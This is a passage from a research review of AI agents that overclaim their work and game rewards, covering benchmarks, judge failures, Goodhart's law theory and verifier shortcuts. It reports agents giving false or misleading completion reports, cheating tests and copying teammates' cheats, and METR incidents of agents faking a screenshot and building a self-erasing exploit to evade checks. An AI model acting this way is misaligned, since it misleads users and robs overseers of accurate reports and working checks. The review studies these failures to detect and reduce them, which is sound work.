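| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 65.0% |
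| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks) | 0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 96.2% |

In one security audit, Claude Fable 5 looked at 41 of the 100 files and read 42% of the lines. Its report began "I read the full service source" and put the total at roughly 2,300 lines in about 100 files. It reported none of the four planted defects. Three were in files it had never opened, and it had seen at least part of the file containing the fourth. In a run on the same task, GPT-5.6-luna read every line and found all four.

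Some misleading reports contained no false statements. In a release check, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, reported that number, and called the unread proofs the main gap in its review.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. The misses came from unread lines, not from the false claim itself. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. But a false claim keeps the user from learning that 59 files remain unopened and asking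 the agent to open them.

In a further 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues required half of the agents to delegate parts of the review to subagents (separate helper agents) and forbade the other half to do so. Delegation raised the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6% and cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, but the number of misleading reports fell from about 276 to 183, so users were better off overall.

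The researchers chose demanding tasks because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews and are weak evidence of how often agents overclaim in ordinary use.

### False claims in everyday coding

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 work reports against the agents' records. The reports came from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%). Their standard is broader than OverclaimBench's because it includes unproven explanations of why a program failed. The developers had chosen to publish their sessions, and Yang and colleagues do not present the figure as a rate for the whole collection.

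They sorted a separate set of 339 claims by type. A user had challenged each claim, and the agent had then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. Some claims belong to more than one type.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", after pushing the changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | "All clean", when the output showed only that a check had run |
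| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | A possible cause of missing sound, presented as established |
| Evidence from the wrong place | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy", based on a check of the previous version |

These shares may not hold for claims that nobody noticed. Most of the examples also involved real work. The agent that pushed to the wrong repository had merged the changes and passed 225 tests. In another case, a developer reported that database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and said they would now exist. But the routine it relied on discarded every command because each one began with a comment, so the developer found the same errors after restarting the server. Nothing in the case suggests the agent knew its repair would fail.

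Correcting a false claim took a median of three further messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent activity. A tenth of cases took more than half an hour.

### Judges that believe the agent

Using a second model to judge an agent's report often fails because judges give credit for confident language. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested judges on simulated customer-service tasks, where a database shows whether the agent changed the booking or issued the refund. Agents ended 616 of 1,730 failed runs by falsely claiming success.

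Advani tried five judge models with several sets of instructions. Given a real success and a failure the agent had reported as a success, the best combination of judge and instructions rated the failure as more suspicious 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 83%. Telling the judges exactly what the task required did not help. The three judges Advani examined more closely gave runs with confident closing language much higher scores for completion, whether or not the runs had succeeded. Most of the judges were old models by 2026, so newer ones may do better.

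False claims made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but 3% in telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani suggests that such checks may discourage false claims, but notes that the telecoms tasks may differ in other ways.

A pass from a weak judge can be poor evidence of success. In a smaller experiment in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B judge 62 customer-service runs, of which 52 had failed. Given general instructions, it passed nine of the failed runs and only two of the ten successful ones. In one of the failed runs it passed, the booking system had replied that the payment did not add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded.

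Quinn and colleagues then revised the judge's instructions automatically, using runs with known outcomes. The new version passed six failed runs instead of nine, and as many successful runs as before. That is a third fewer wrong passes, though the paper reports "roughly half", and a difference of three runs could easily be chance.

Capable judges do much better when developers tell them what to check. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the agents' reports and records and asked it to find any unfaithful claims, it caught 59.7% of them. With a procedure that covered the four categories above, it caught 87.0% and raised fewer false alarms. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in runs on a simulated support desk, including four types that a judge could not detect from the agent's reply. A judge told to check every step caught every fault of those four types and flagged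 none of the 100 faultless runs. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that the best judges were 88% to 95% accurate on five tests of agents that operate mobile phones.

None of these experiments trained an agent to satisfy the judge. Yang and colleagues warn that agents trained against an imperfect detector of false claims may learn to evade it.

### Greenblatt's explanation

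In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt proposed a cause for such behaviour in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. His account rests mainly on his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for large, difficult tasks, often without supervision. He found that the models often stopped early, said they had finished and played down what was missing. They tended to skip parts that were difficult and hard to check.

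In one case he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks in parallel. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program still used the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. In its report, the agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old functions for compatibility.

Greenblatt calls the general tendency apparent-success-seeking. He thinks it comes mainly from reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to grade. If a grader can't tell finished work from work that only looks finished, both earn the same reward, and the second usually takes less effort.

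A small calculation shows how strong this incentive could be. Suppose an agent that tries its best finishes 60% of its tasks. The grader sees only the agent's report, and accepts 95% of true claims to have finished, 80% of false ones and 20% of honest admissions that the work is incomplete.

| Agent's behaviour | Accepted by a grader that sees only the report | Accepted by a grader that checks the record |
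|---|---|---|
| Tries its best and reports honestly | 65% | 65% |
| Tries its best and always claims success | 89% | 59% |
| Never finishes and always claims success | 80% | 5% |

With the first grader, an agent that never finishes anything earns more reward than an honest agent that usually succeeds. The last column assumes that a grader that can see the record accepts only 5% of false claims, and in that case the honest agent earns the most. Rewards for completed steps can fail in a similar way, because an agent may earn them without finishing the task.

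Greenblatt also used separate copies of the model as reviewers, much like the critics that developers use at run time. This helped, but some write-ups convinced reviewers that the agent had achieved something it had not, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer to look for that exact kind of cheating. He gives no figures for how often this happened. He says reviewers' ratings could be surprisingly poor guides to real progress, partly because runs that cheated and exaggerated achieved less but looked better. If that also happens in training, choosing the best-reviewed run would select for cheating.

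He attributes the behaviour of the models he used to a mixture of learned habits that had earned high scores in training. He does not think they had coherent goals of their own or were sabotaging his work.

### Limited ability or a learned habit

Some employees of AI labs accept many of these observations but still describe current models as fairly well aligned. One of them replied to Greenblatt that today's models do not scheme against their training or plan to cover up their mistakes, and that they generally admit them when asked directly. Many researchers had feared that models this capable would do worse. Greenblatt agreed that models usually admit their mistakes when asked, but was less sure that they never try to hide them.

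Others pointed out that many of the failures could come from limited ability. An agent may lose track of what it has read, misunderstand a vague request or believe that a faulty repair works. Greenblatt concedes that he often could not tell which explanation was right. One result from Smyth and colleagues supports limited ability, because the model seems to have missed an error rather than hidden it. When they gave the model a single flawed proof, some runs approved it after restating the faulty step in its correct form, apparently because the model recognised a familiar argument and did not check the step as written.

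Limited ability explains other results less well. The files in OverclaimBench fitted into the models' context windows, and more capable models within the Claude and GPT families were no more honest about incomplete reviews. When Greenblatt asked his agents whether they had followed all of their instructions, they usually said immediately that they had not finished. So they had the information, although they may not have used it when writing their reports.

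Two experiments would help to separate the explanations. Researchers could ask an agent to list the files it had not opened, just before or after it wrote its report. If the list was accurate but the report claimed a complete review, that would rule out poor memory. They could also train two copies of a model on the same tasks, rewarding one for its report alone and the other for a report that matched the record of its actions. If only the first copy learned to overclaim, the reward would be the cause.

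Nobody has published the second experiment for the kind of overclaiming that OverclaimBench measures. OverclaimBench and the study by Yang and colleagues show what agents do, and Smyth and colleagues say that they did not test why. Greenblatt's account of the cause is an informed guess. There is some evidence from elsewhere that training can have this effect:

- OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, as Smyth and colleagues report. The company responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.
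- Yang and colleagues cite an experiment called Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model learned to predict what an agent's tools would return. It began to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate.

The second case shows that rewards from a judge can teach a model to claim success, but that model was simulating an agent's surroundings, not reporting on its own work. Smyth and colleagues also suggest that training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they reported. Training would then never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. A model might have learned only to claim success, and on longer tasks its claims would no longer match its work.

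### METR's assessment of the laboratories

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked for misaligned behaviour in the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes this pilot assessment, for which all four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main conclusion is that such agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people knowing. METR does not report that this happened.

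According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the newsletter Secure AI Now, METR's assessment documented 44 incidents in which agents went beyond their tasks, deceived the people in charge of them, or both. One agent made a fake screenshot, and another designed an exploit that would erase itself after running, to avoid checks for altered files. Such cases are evidence that models sometimes take steps to hide what they do. The count does not show how common these incidents are without the number of runs they came from.

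According to the same newsletter, agents cheated in 16% of successful runs on METR's hardest tasks. Smyth and colleagues also cite METR's finding that cheating was concentrated on the hardest tasks. Both explanations predict this pattern, because an agent that cannot succeed honestly has more to gain from appearing to succeed.

### How cheating spreads in teams of agents

A false success can also affect other agents that see it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly copies of GPT-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Agents were instructed not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for example by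 writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Nobody had suggested cheating, but the instructions for teams said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 team agents cheated. When Vaid gave the sentence to single agents, 30 of 68 did. Telling agents how the system judged success was therefore enough to make many of them focus on passing the visible tests and ignore the rule.

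When agents saw a record of a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of them cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Other models also copied accepted cheats. For example, seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Agents often cheated even after seeing that an earlier cheat had been rejected. Vaid had an AI reviewer read the submissions, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 34% still cheated. This is about the same as the 33% in the first experiment, where there was no cheat to copy, so this result alone does not show that agents copy rejected cheats. The evidence is clearer for cheats that were first accepted. When the record showed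 a cheat as accepted, 96% of agents copied it, and 68% still did when a further line said that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheat's author.

Vaid suggests that agents copy cheats because the word "accepted" acts as permission and because the cheat itself provides working code for passing a test that honest agents always fail. Copying changed when only the label changed, which supports the first reason, and agents also copied rejected cheats, which supports the second. The experiments involved no training, so they show how an agent's surroundings can lead it to cheat, but not how it acquired the tendency.

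Warnings worked best when they came early. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was marked as accepted. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which would make it harder for one false success to become an example for the rest of the team.

### Greenblatt's forecast of improvement

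In April 2026 Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 70% that within a year the problems he described would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using AI, and about 45% that they would almost disappear. Claude Opus 5.5's behaviour in Vaid's experiments fits that forecast. Greenblatt had seen Opus 4.6 cheat in well over half of its runs on some kinds of task, while the later Opus 5.5 followed the rule every time in Vaid's experiments. The tasks were different, so the comparison does not measure an improvement. Other models still cheated often in Vaid's experiments. When the record contained three accepted cheats, GPT-5.6-luna cheated every time and GPT-5.6-terra 68% of the time.

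Greenblatt's forecast was about tasks near the limit of what each new model can do, whereas Vaid used programming problems with a single faulty test. The forecast also covered exaggerated reports, which an agent can write without cheating, and Greenblatt was less confident that those would become rare. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on work that programs cannot check and that human experts often disagree about.

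## When a correlated signal survives optimisation

In the three-branch example, self-certainty was strongly correlated with correctness at first but failed under training. A signal with a much weaker correlation can stay useful under heavy selection. The outcome depends on the kind of errors in the signal and on whether optimisation makes those errors more common.

### Four ways a signal can fail

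Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four kinds of failure.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high signal also chooses errors that happen to raise it | A coach who picks basketball players by height misses better, shorter ones |
| Extremal | At extreme values, the usual relationship between signal and goal no longer holds | A wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit |
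| Causal | Raising the signal does not raise the goal, because the signal was not its cause | A teacher changes students' grades, and they learn nothing |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the signal | People breed cobras to collect a reward for dead ones |

The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), and the cobra story, set in colonial India, may not be true.

The four kinds often occur together. The rare wrong branch in the self-certainty example is an extremal failure, because the original correlation came from outputs that almost never included that branch. Rewarding answer length can be a causal failure. In an example from Gao and colleagues, informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so padding an answer raises its score without improving it.

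Gao and colleagues did not expect their 2022 experiments to capture adversarial failure, because their models were not capable enough to actively manipulate a reward model. They warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could. By early 2026, METR had documented an agent that faked a screenshot.

### Normal and heavy-tailed errors

Regressional failure is the mildest kind, because selection still helps. Suppose the true value v of an answer follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The signal u is v plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance σ². For a given signal, the probability density of each possible value is proportional to

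e^(−v²/2) × e^(−(u − v)²/(2σ²))

The first factor makes extreme values unlikely, and the second makes large errors unlikely. Completing the square shows that v again follows a normal distribution, with mean

u/(1 + σ²)

If σ² is 1, an answer with a signal of 2 has an expected value of 1, and an answer with a signal of 6 has an expected value of 3. Picking the answer with the highest signal out of 100 gives an average value of 1.77, compared with 2.51 when picking with a perfect scorer. With 1,000 answers, the averages are 2.29 and 3.24.

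*Embedded Agency* describes this failure as apparently the easiest to handle, because Bayes' theorem supplies the correction. The correction changes decisions when some scores are more reliable than others. A score of 3 with an error variance of 3 has an expected value of 0.75. A score of 2 with an error variance of 1 has an expected value of 1, so the lower score is the better choice.

All of this relies on large errors being extremely rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution they are more common, because the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. The table compares normal errors with heavy-tailed errors from Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. Both kinds of error have a variance of 3, and both signals have a correlation of 0.5 with the true value.

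| Signal | Expected value with normal errors | Expected value with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

With normal errors, a signal of 20 requires both an unusually good answer and an unusually large error. With heavy-tailed errors, a signal of 20 is far more likely to come from an average answer with an enormous error. But the signal with heavy-tailed errors is the better guide at values of 2 and 3, so an audit of ordinary outputs could make the signal that later fails look better.

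*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if value and error are independent and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for ever higher signals eventually returns outputs of only average value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the signal is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. It also proves that the tail of the discrepancy between signal and goal determines which form occurs.

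Light tails are not enough if the errors depend on the value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the signal is exact for very good and very bad answers, but has normal errors for answers with values between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every value. Even so, a very high signal nearly always comes from a middling answer with a large error, so selection soon stops helping. (They give the limit of the expected value as 0. It is actually 1, because the best of the middling answers need the smallest errors to reach a high signal.)

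A judge's errors usually depend on the quality of the answer. A response that consists only of "Thought process:" is always wrong, so if the judge accepts it, training for the judge's approval favours wrong answers. True success can then fall below its starting level rather than just return to it.

### Why a KL penalty can fail

Developers use a KL penalty to keep a policy close to its starting point, where the signal was reliable. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

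Suppose the starting model's average score is 0 and its chance of scoring above some large number x is 1/x³. A new policy raises that chance to 10/x and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by more than 10, whatever x is.

| Outputs that score | Frequency under the starting model | Frequency under the new policy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
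| Above 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| Above 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 |

The policy in the last row behaves normally in 999 of every 1,000 answers. If its high scores come from scoring errors, the average score has risen sharply while the real quality of its answers has hardly changed. With β at 0.1, the penalty would be only 0.002. If the chance of scoring above x were e^(−x) instead, the divergence would be 9.7 in the first row and about 10 in the others, so the penalty would not shrink towards zero.

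Kwa and colleagues also show that if value and error are independent and light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty raises true value without limit. They found that two open reward models' scores on text from a chat model looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. Training may also never find the extreme policies in the theorem.

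However, Gao and colleagues' reward models failed under optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think this was probably because error and value were not independent. Limiting a reward to a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, rules out heavy tails but does not remove this dependence.

The usual penalty can also fail when an agent takes many actions in a row. Laidlaw and colleagues tested a simulated insulin controller for people with diabetes, with a proxy reward that put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. Giving slightly less insulin each time barely changed the controller's distribution of actions, but eventually pushed blood glucose far outside the healthy range. The table shows the true score in thousands, where higher is better.

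| Training of the insulin controller | True score |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −599.0 |
| Proxy reward, KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| Proxy reward, penalty on states and actions | −47.6 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

The most successful penalty measured changes in the patient's condition as well as in the doses. For a chatbot that writes a single answer, penalising actions alone is the same as penalising states and actions together. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

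### Signals that are safe under any optimisation

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. They proved that, when policies can choose their actions at random, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same score. The proof assumes finite numbers of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

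One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. The owner rewards it only for cleaning the attic and the bedroom. If the robot has to follow a fixed plan, a plan with a higher reward is never worth less to the owner, because it cleans at least one more of the rewarded rooms, which makes up for the kitchen if the robot neglects it.

Random choices remove this protection. A robot that cleans only the attic, on half of all days, earns an average reward of 0.5, and its work is worth 0.5 a day to the owner. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, every day, earns no reward, but its work is worth 1 a day. Language models choose their tokens at random, so the strict result applies to them. Potential-based rewards for progress are safe because they leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

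Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts any pair of policies that the two rewards rank differently, including policies that training would almost never reach. So a reward can count as hackable and still never lead to hacking, especially when optimisation is limited.

### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues ask only whether an optimised policy does worse than the starting one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. It allows a guarantee that depends on r, the correlation between signal and goal under the starting policy:

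true gain ≥ [signal gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] ÷ r

Both gains are measured in standard deviations of the starting policy's scores. The quantity χ² (chi-squared) measures how far behaviour has changed. It is the ratio of each action's new frequency to its old frequency in the same situation, averaged over the new behaviour, minus 1.

In the first worked example of a reviewer, r was 0.85. If the model goes from 60% right to always right, each right answer becomes 1.67 times as common, so χ² is 0.67. The rise in approval then guarantees a real gain of at least 16 percentage points, and the actual gain is 40. If the model instead always uses the trick that once made up 4 answers in 1,000, the trick becomes 250 times as common and χ² is 249. The lower bound on the real gain is then far below zero, so the rise in approval doesn't guarantee any improvement.

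KL divergence separates the two cases much less sharply, with values of 5.5 and 0.5, so Laidlaw and colleagues recommend χ² for the penalty. In their language-model test, the χ² penalty gave a true score of 16.94, slightly above the 16.81 with KL.

Using the guarantee requires estimating r from true scores for a sample of the starting policy's behaviour. The guarantee also holds only if the optimised policy sticks to behaviour that the starting policy sometimes showed, because a correlation contains no information about behaviour that never occurred.

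### Stopping before the true score falls

If optimising a signal helps at first and does harm later, developers can try to stop before the harm begins. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues optimised randomly generated proxy rewards in small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments.

The geometric explanation treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. A reward is a direction in this space, and the limits on what a policy can do set the boundaries of the region where policies can lie.

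Imagine a walker who wants to go north but follows a compass that points north-east. At first, every step takes the walker further north. Then the walker reaches a wall that runs 20° south of east. Sliding along the wall still brings the walker further in the compass's direction, but it leads south.

Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for stopping in time. Optimisation should stop when the signal's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its highest possible rate, where θ is the largest possible angle between the signal's direction and the goal's. For an angle of 45°, the threshold is 0.71 metres of compass progress per metre walked. Walking along the wall gains only 0.42 metres per metre, so the walker stops.

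The rule prevented every such decline in the tests, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it has to stop optimisation as soon as the reward for any goal within the angle might fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising. If developers underestimate the angle, the true reward can still fall. The rule also requires the frequencies of states and actions, which take a lot of resources to estimate for a large system.

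### Arguments that hacking is unavoidable

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) argue that reward hacking is a structural result of optimisation, not a bug that developers can fix. Their main proof assumes that work has several qualities, that evaluation does not capture all of them, that training responds to evaluation, and that the agent has limited effort.

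Suppose code has two equally important qualities, correctness and clarity, and each is worth the square root of the effort spent on it. With 100 units of effort, an even split gives the best total, 14.1. If only correctness affects the reward, the agent may come to weight clarity half as much as correctness. It then spends 80 units on correctness and 20 on clarity, for a total of 13.4.

Wang and Huang prove that some shortfall of this kind always occurs in their model. But if the agent could manage only 50 units of useful effort before training, split evenly, its total was 10. Training has left it well above that starting point, though still short of the ideal. Laidlaw and colleagues would not count this as reward hacking. The proof therefore shows that incomplete evaluation keeps the agent below the ideal, but not that optimisation eventually makes results worse.

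Most real work fits the premises, but Wang and Huang also assume that effort spent on one quality is lost to the others. Careful reasoning can make code both more correct and clearer, and they accept that such overlap reduces the problem. They also argue that a single overall score cannot solve the problem because one number cannot represent many qualities, but the developer's goal in their model is itself a single number. A score that matched that goal exactly would cause no distortion, however many qualities lay behind it, so the problem depends on whether the score leaves out something important.

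Wang and Huang add that agents with more tools will be harder to evaluate, because each pair of tools can interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and 50 tools form 1,225. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, the share of qualities it covers approaches zero. However, a test of the final result can exercise many pairs at once. The prediction could be tested by giving the same model more tools, but Wang and Huang leave this to future work.

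Neth's forthcoming philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization* examines when optimisation makes things worse than they were. In one example, the total value is happiness x plus beauty y, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20. Maximising happiness alone gives x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. That is a loss for a world that starts with 3 of each, a total of 6, but a small gain for one that starts with 2 of each, a total of 4.

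Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had earlier proposed a condition under which over-optimisation is certain to occur. Neth argues that the condition is too weak, because it predicts harm only if the neglected qualities can fall far enough, and also too strong, because it excludes any measure of value that has a lowest possible level.

Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, under which optimising a signal to its limit eventually makes things worse. The condition holds when some quality that the signal ignores is currently above its minimum, and every possible outcome with that quality at its minimum is worse than the present. Legal advice plausibly meets this condition, because no number of citations makes up for never answering the question.

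Neth's result concerns the long run and does not predict how soon the harm begins. Developers rarely optimise to the limit, and many of the signals in earlier sections produced real gains at first. Neth suggests stopping when things start to get worse, which requires a way to detect the decline.

### Code that passes tests but would not be merged

Running tests is one of the stronger ways to notice when a signal no longer tracks success, but tests can also leave out part of the goal. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared test results with the judgement of people who maintain the software. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 contributions from AI agents and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests.

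That figure allows for inconsistency among the maintainers, who also reviewed human-written code as a baseline. For example, if maintainers accepted 80% of the human contributions and 40% of the agents', the agents' adjusted rate would be 50%. Some rejections were about code quality, but The Decoder reports that many were for functional errors, including cases where the agent had not fixed the underlying problem.

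METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The agents dated from mid-2024 to mid-to-late 2025 and, unlike human developers, could not revise their work after feedback. The study also does not show that the agents had learned to exploit the tests, since an incomplete repair made in good faith would produce the same result.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests taken from real projects can be too strict because developers wrote them to check one specific change rather than every valid solution.

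The tests still seem to track real progress. According to a daily.dev summary of METR's study, quality as judged by maintainers may be improving more slowly than test scores, though the evidence for this is weaker. If so, test scores are becoming a less reliable signal of quality, but the two still rise together.

### Right answers without the intended reasoning

Models can also learn to satisfy a program that checks answers. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a general rule for telling them apart. A valid rule might be that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. Some models instead listed the eastbound trains one by one. A checker that tests the rule only on the original trains accepts such a list.

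To detect the shortcut, the researchers renamed only the trains and cars. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails. GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which had trained on automatically checked answers, used the shortcut, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which had not, never did. The models took 40 shortcuts on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini took none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some shortcuts looked like general rules but named particular cars.

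These models differ in many ways besides their training, so Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of the same model. They rewarded one using the original checker and the other using the stricter version that renames the objects. The first copy increasingly passed the original check while failing the stricter one, and the second showed almost no such gap. The evidence comes from a single benchmark, but it shows that training with a weak checker can produce the shortcut and that a small change to the checker can prevent it.

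Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for right answers that models reached by guessing, searching or recalling a formula instead of deriving them. The share of such solutions rose from 2.2% on common problems to 28.3% on Olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test across many subjects. Across the models tested, 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers marked correct were of this kind. The true rates may be higher, because the automatic detector found only 61% of the cases that experts identified.

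The researchers then told a model to avoid shortcuts and to abstain if it had no valid derivation. Its accuracy on a set of hard mathematics problems fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, but the share of answers that were both right and properly derived fell only from 41.2% to 35.2%.

Whether such answers count as failures depends on the goal. One model had to find six consecutive primes with a given product. It estimated their size, tested nearby numbers and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the matching product proves that the answer is right. The shortcut doesn't matter to someone who only needs the primes, but it makes the score less useful to a developer who wants to measure mathematical reasoning.

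### What a check needs

A check has to be independent of the policy, meaning the policy can change the verdict only by doing the work. Majority voting lacks this independence, since training changes both the answers and the vote. Test files that an agent can edit have the same weakness. A separate judge is only partly independent if it shares the policy's misunderstandings.

The check also has to cover the real goal. For the shop's invoice program, that would mean testing several refunds, a partial refund and a refund for an earlier month, then having whoever has to maintain the code review it. Wider coverage doesn't always take much extra work, as the example of the renamed trains shows.

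Finally, the check should have few errors that the policy can exploit. Consistent errors are more dangerous than random ones, especially if the policy already tends to trigger them. Adding more checks helps only if their errors differ. If each of five independent tests catches half of all faulty programs, only about 3% of faulty programs pass all five. But if all five tests miss the same fault, and a tenth of faulty programs have it, at least 10% of faulty programs will pass. Training can then make that fault more common.

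For essays, advice and much other work, no affordable check meets all of these conditions. Developers can still use an imperfect signal for light selection or short training runs while people carefully verify a random sample of the results. If the sample has 400 outputs and about half succeed, the margin of error is about five percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a collapse in the success rate but could hide a slow decline.
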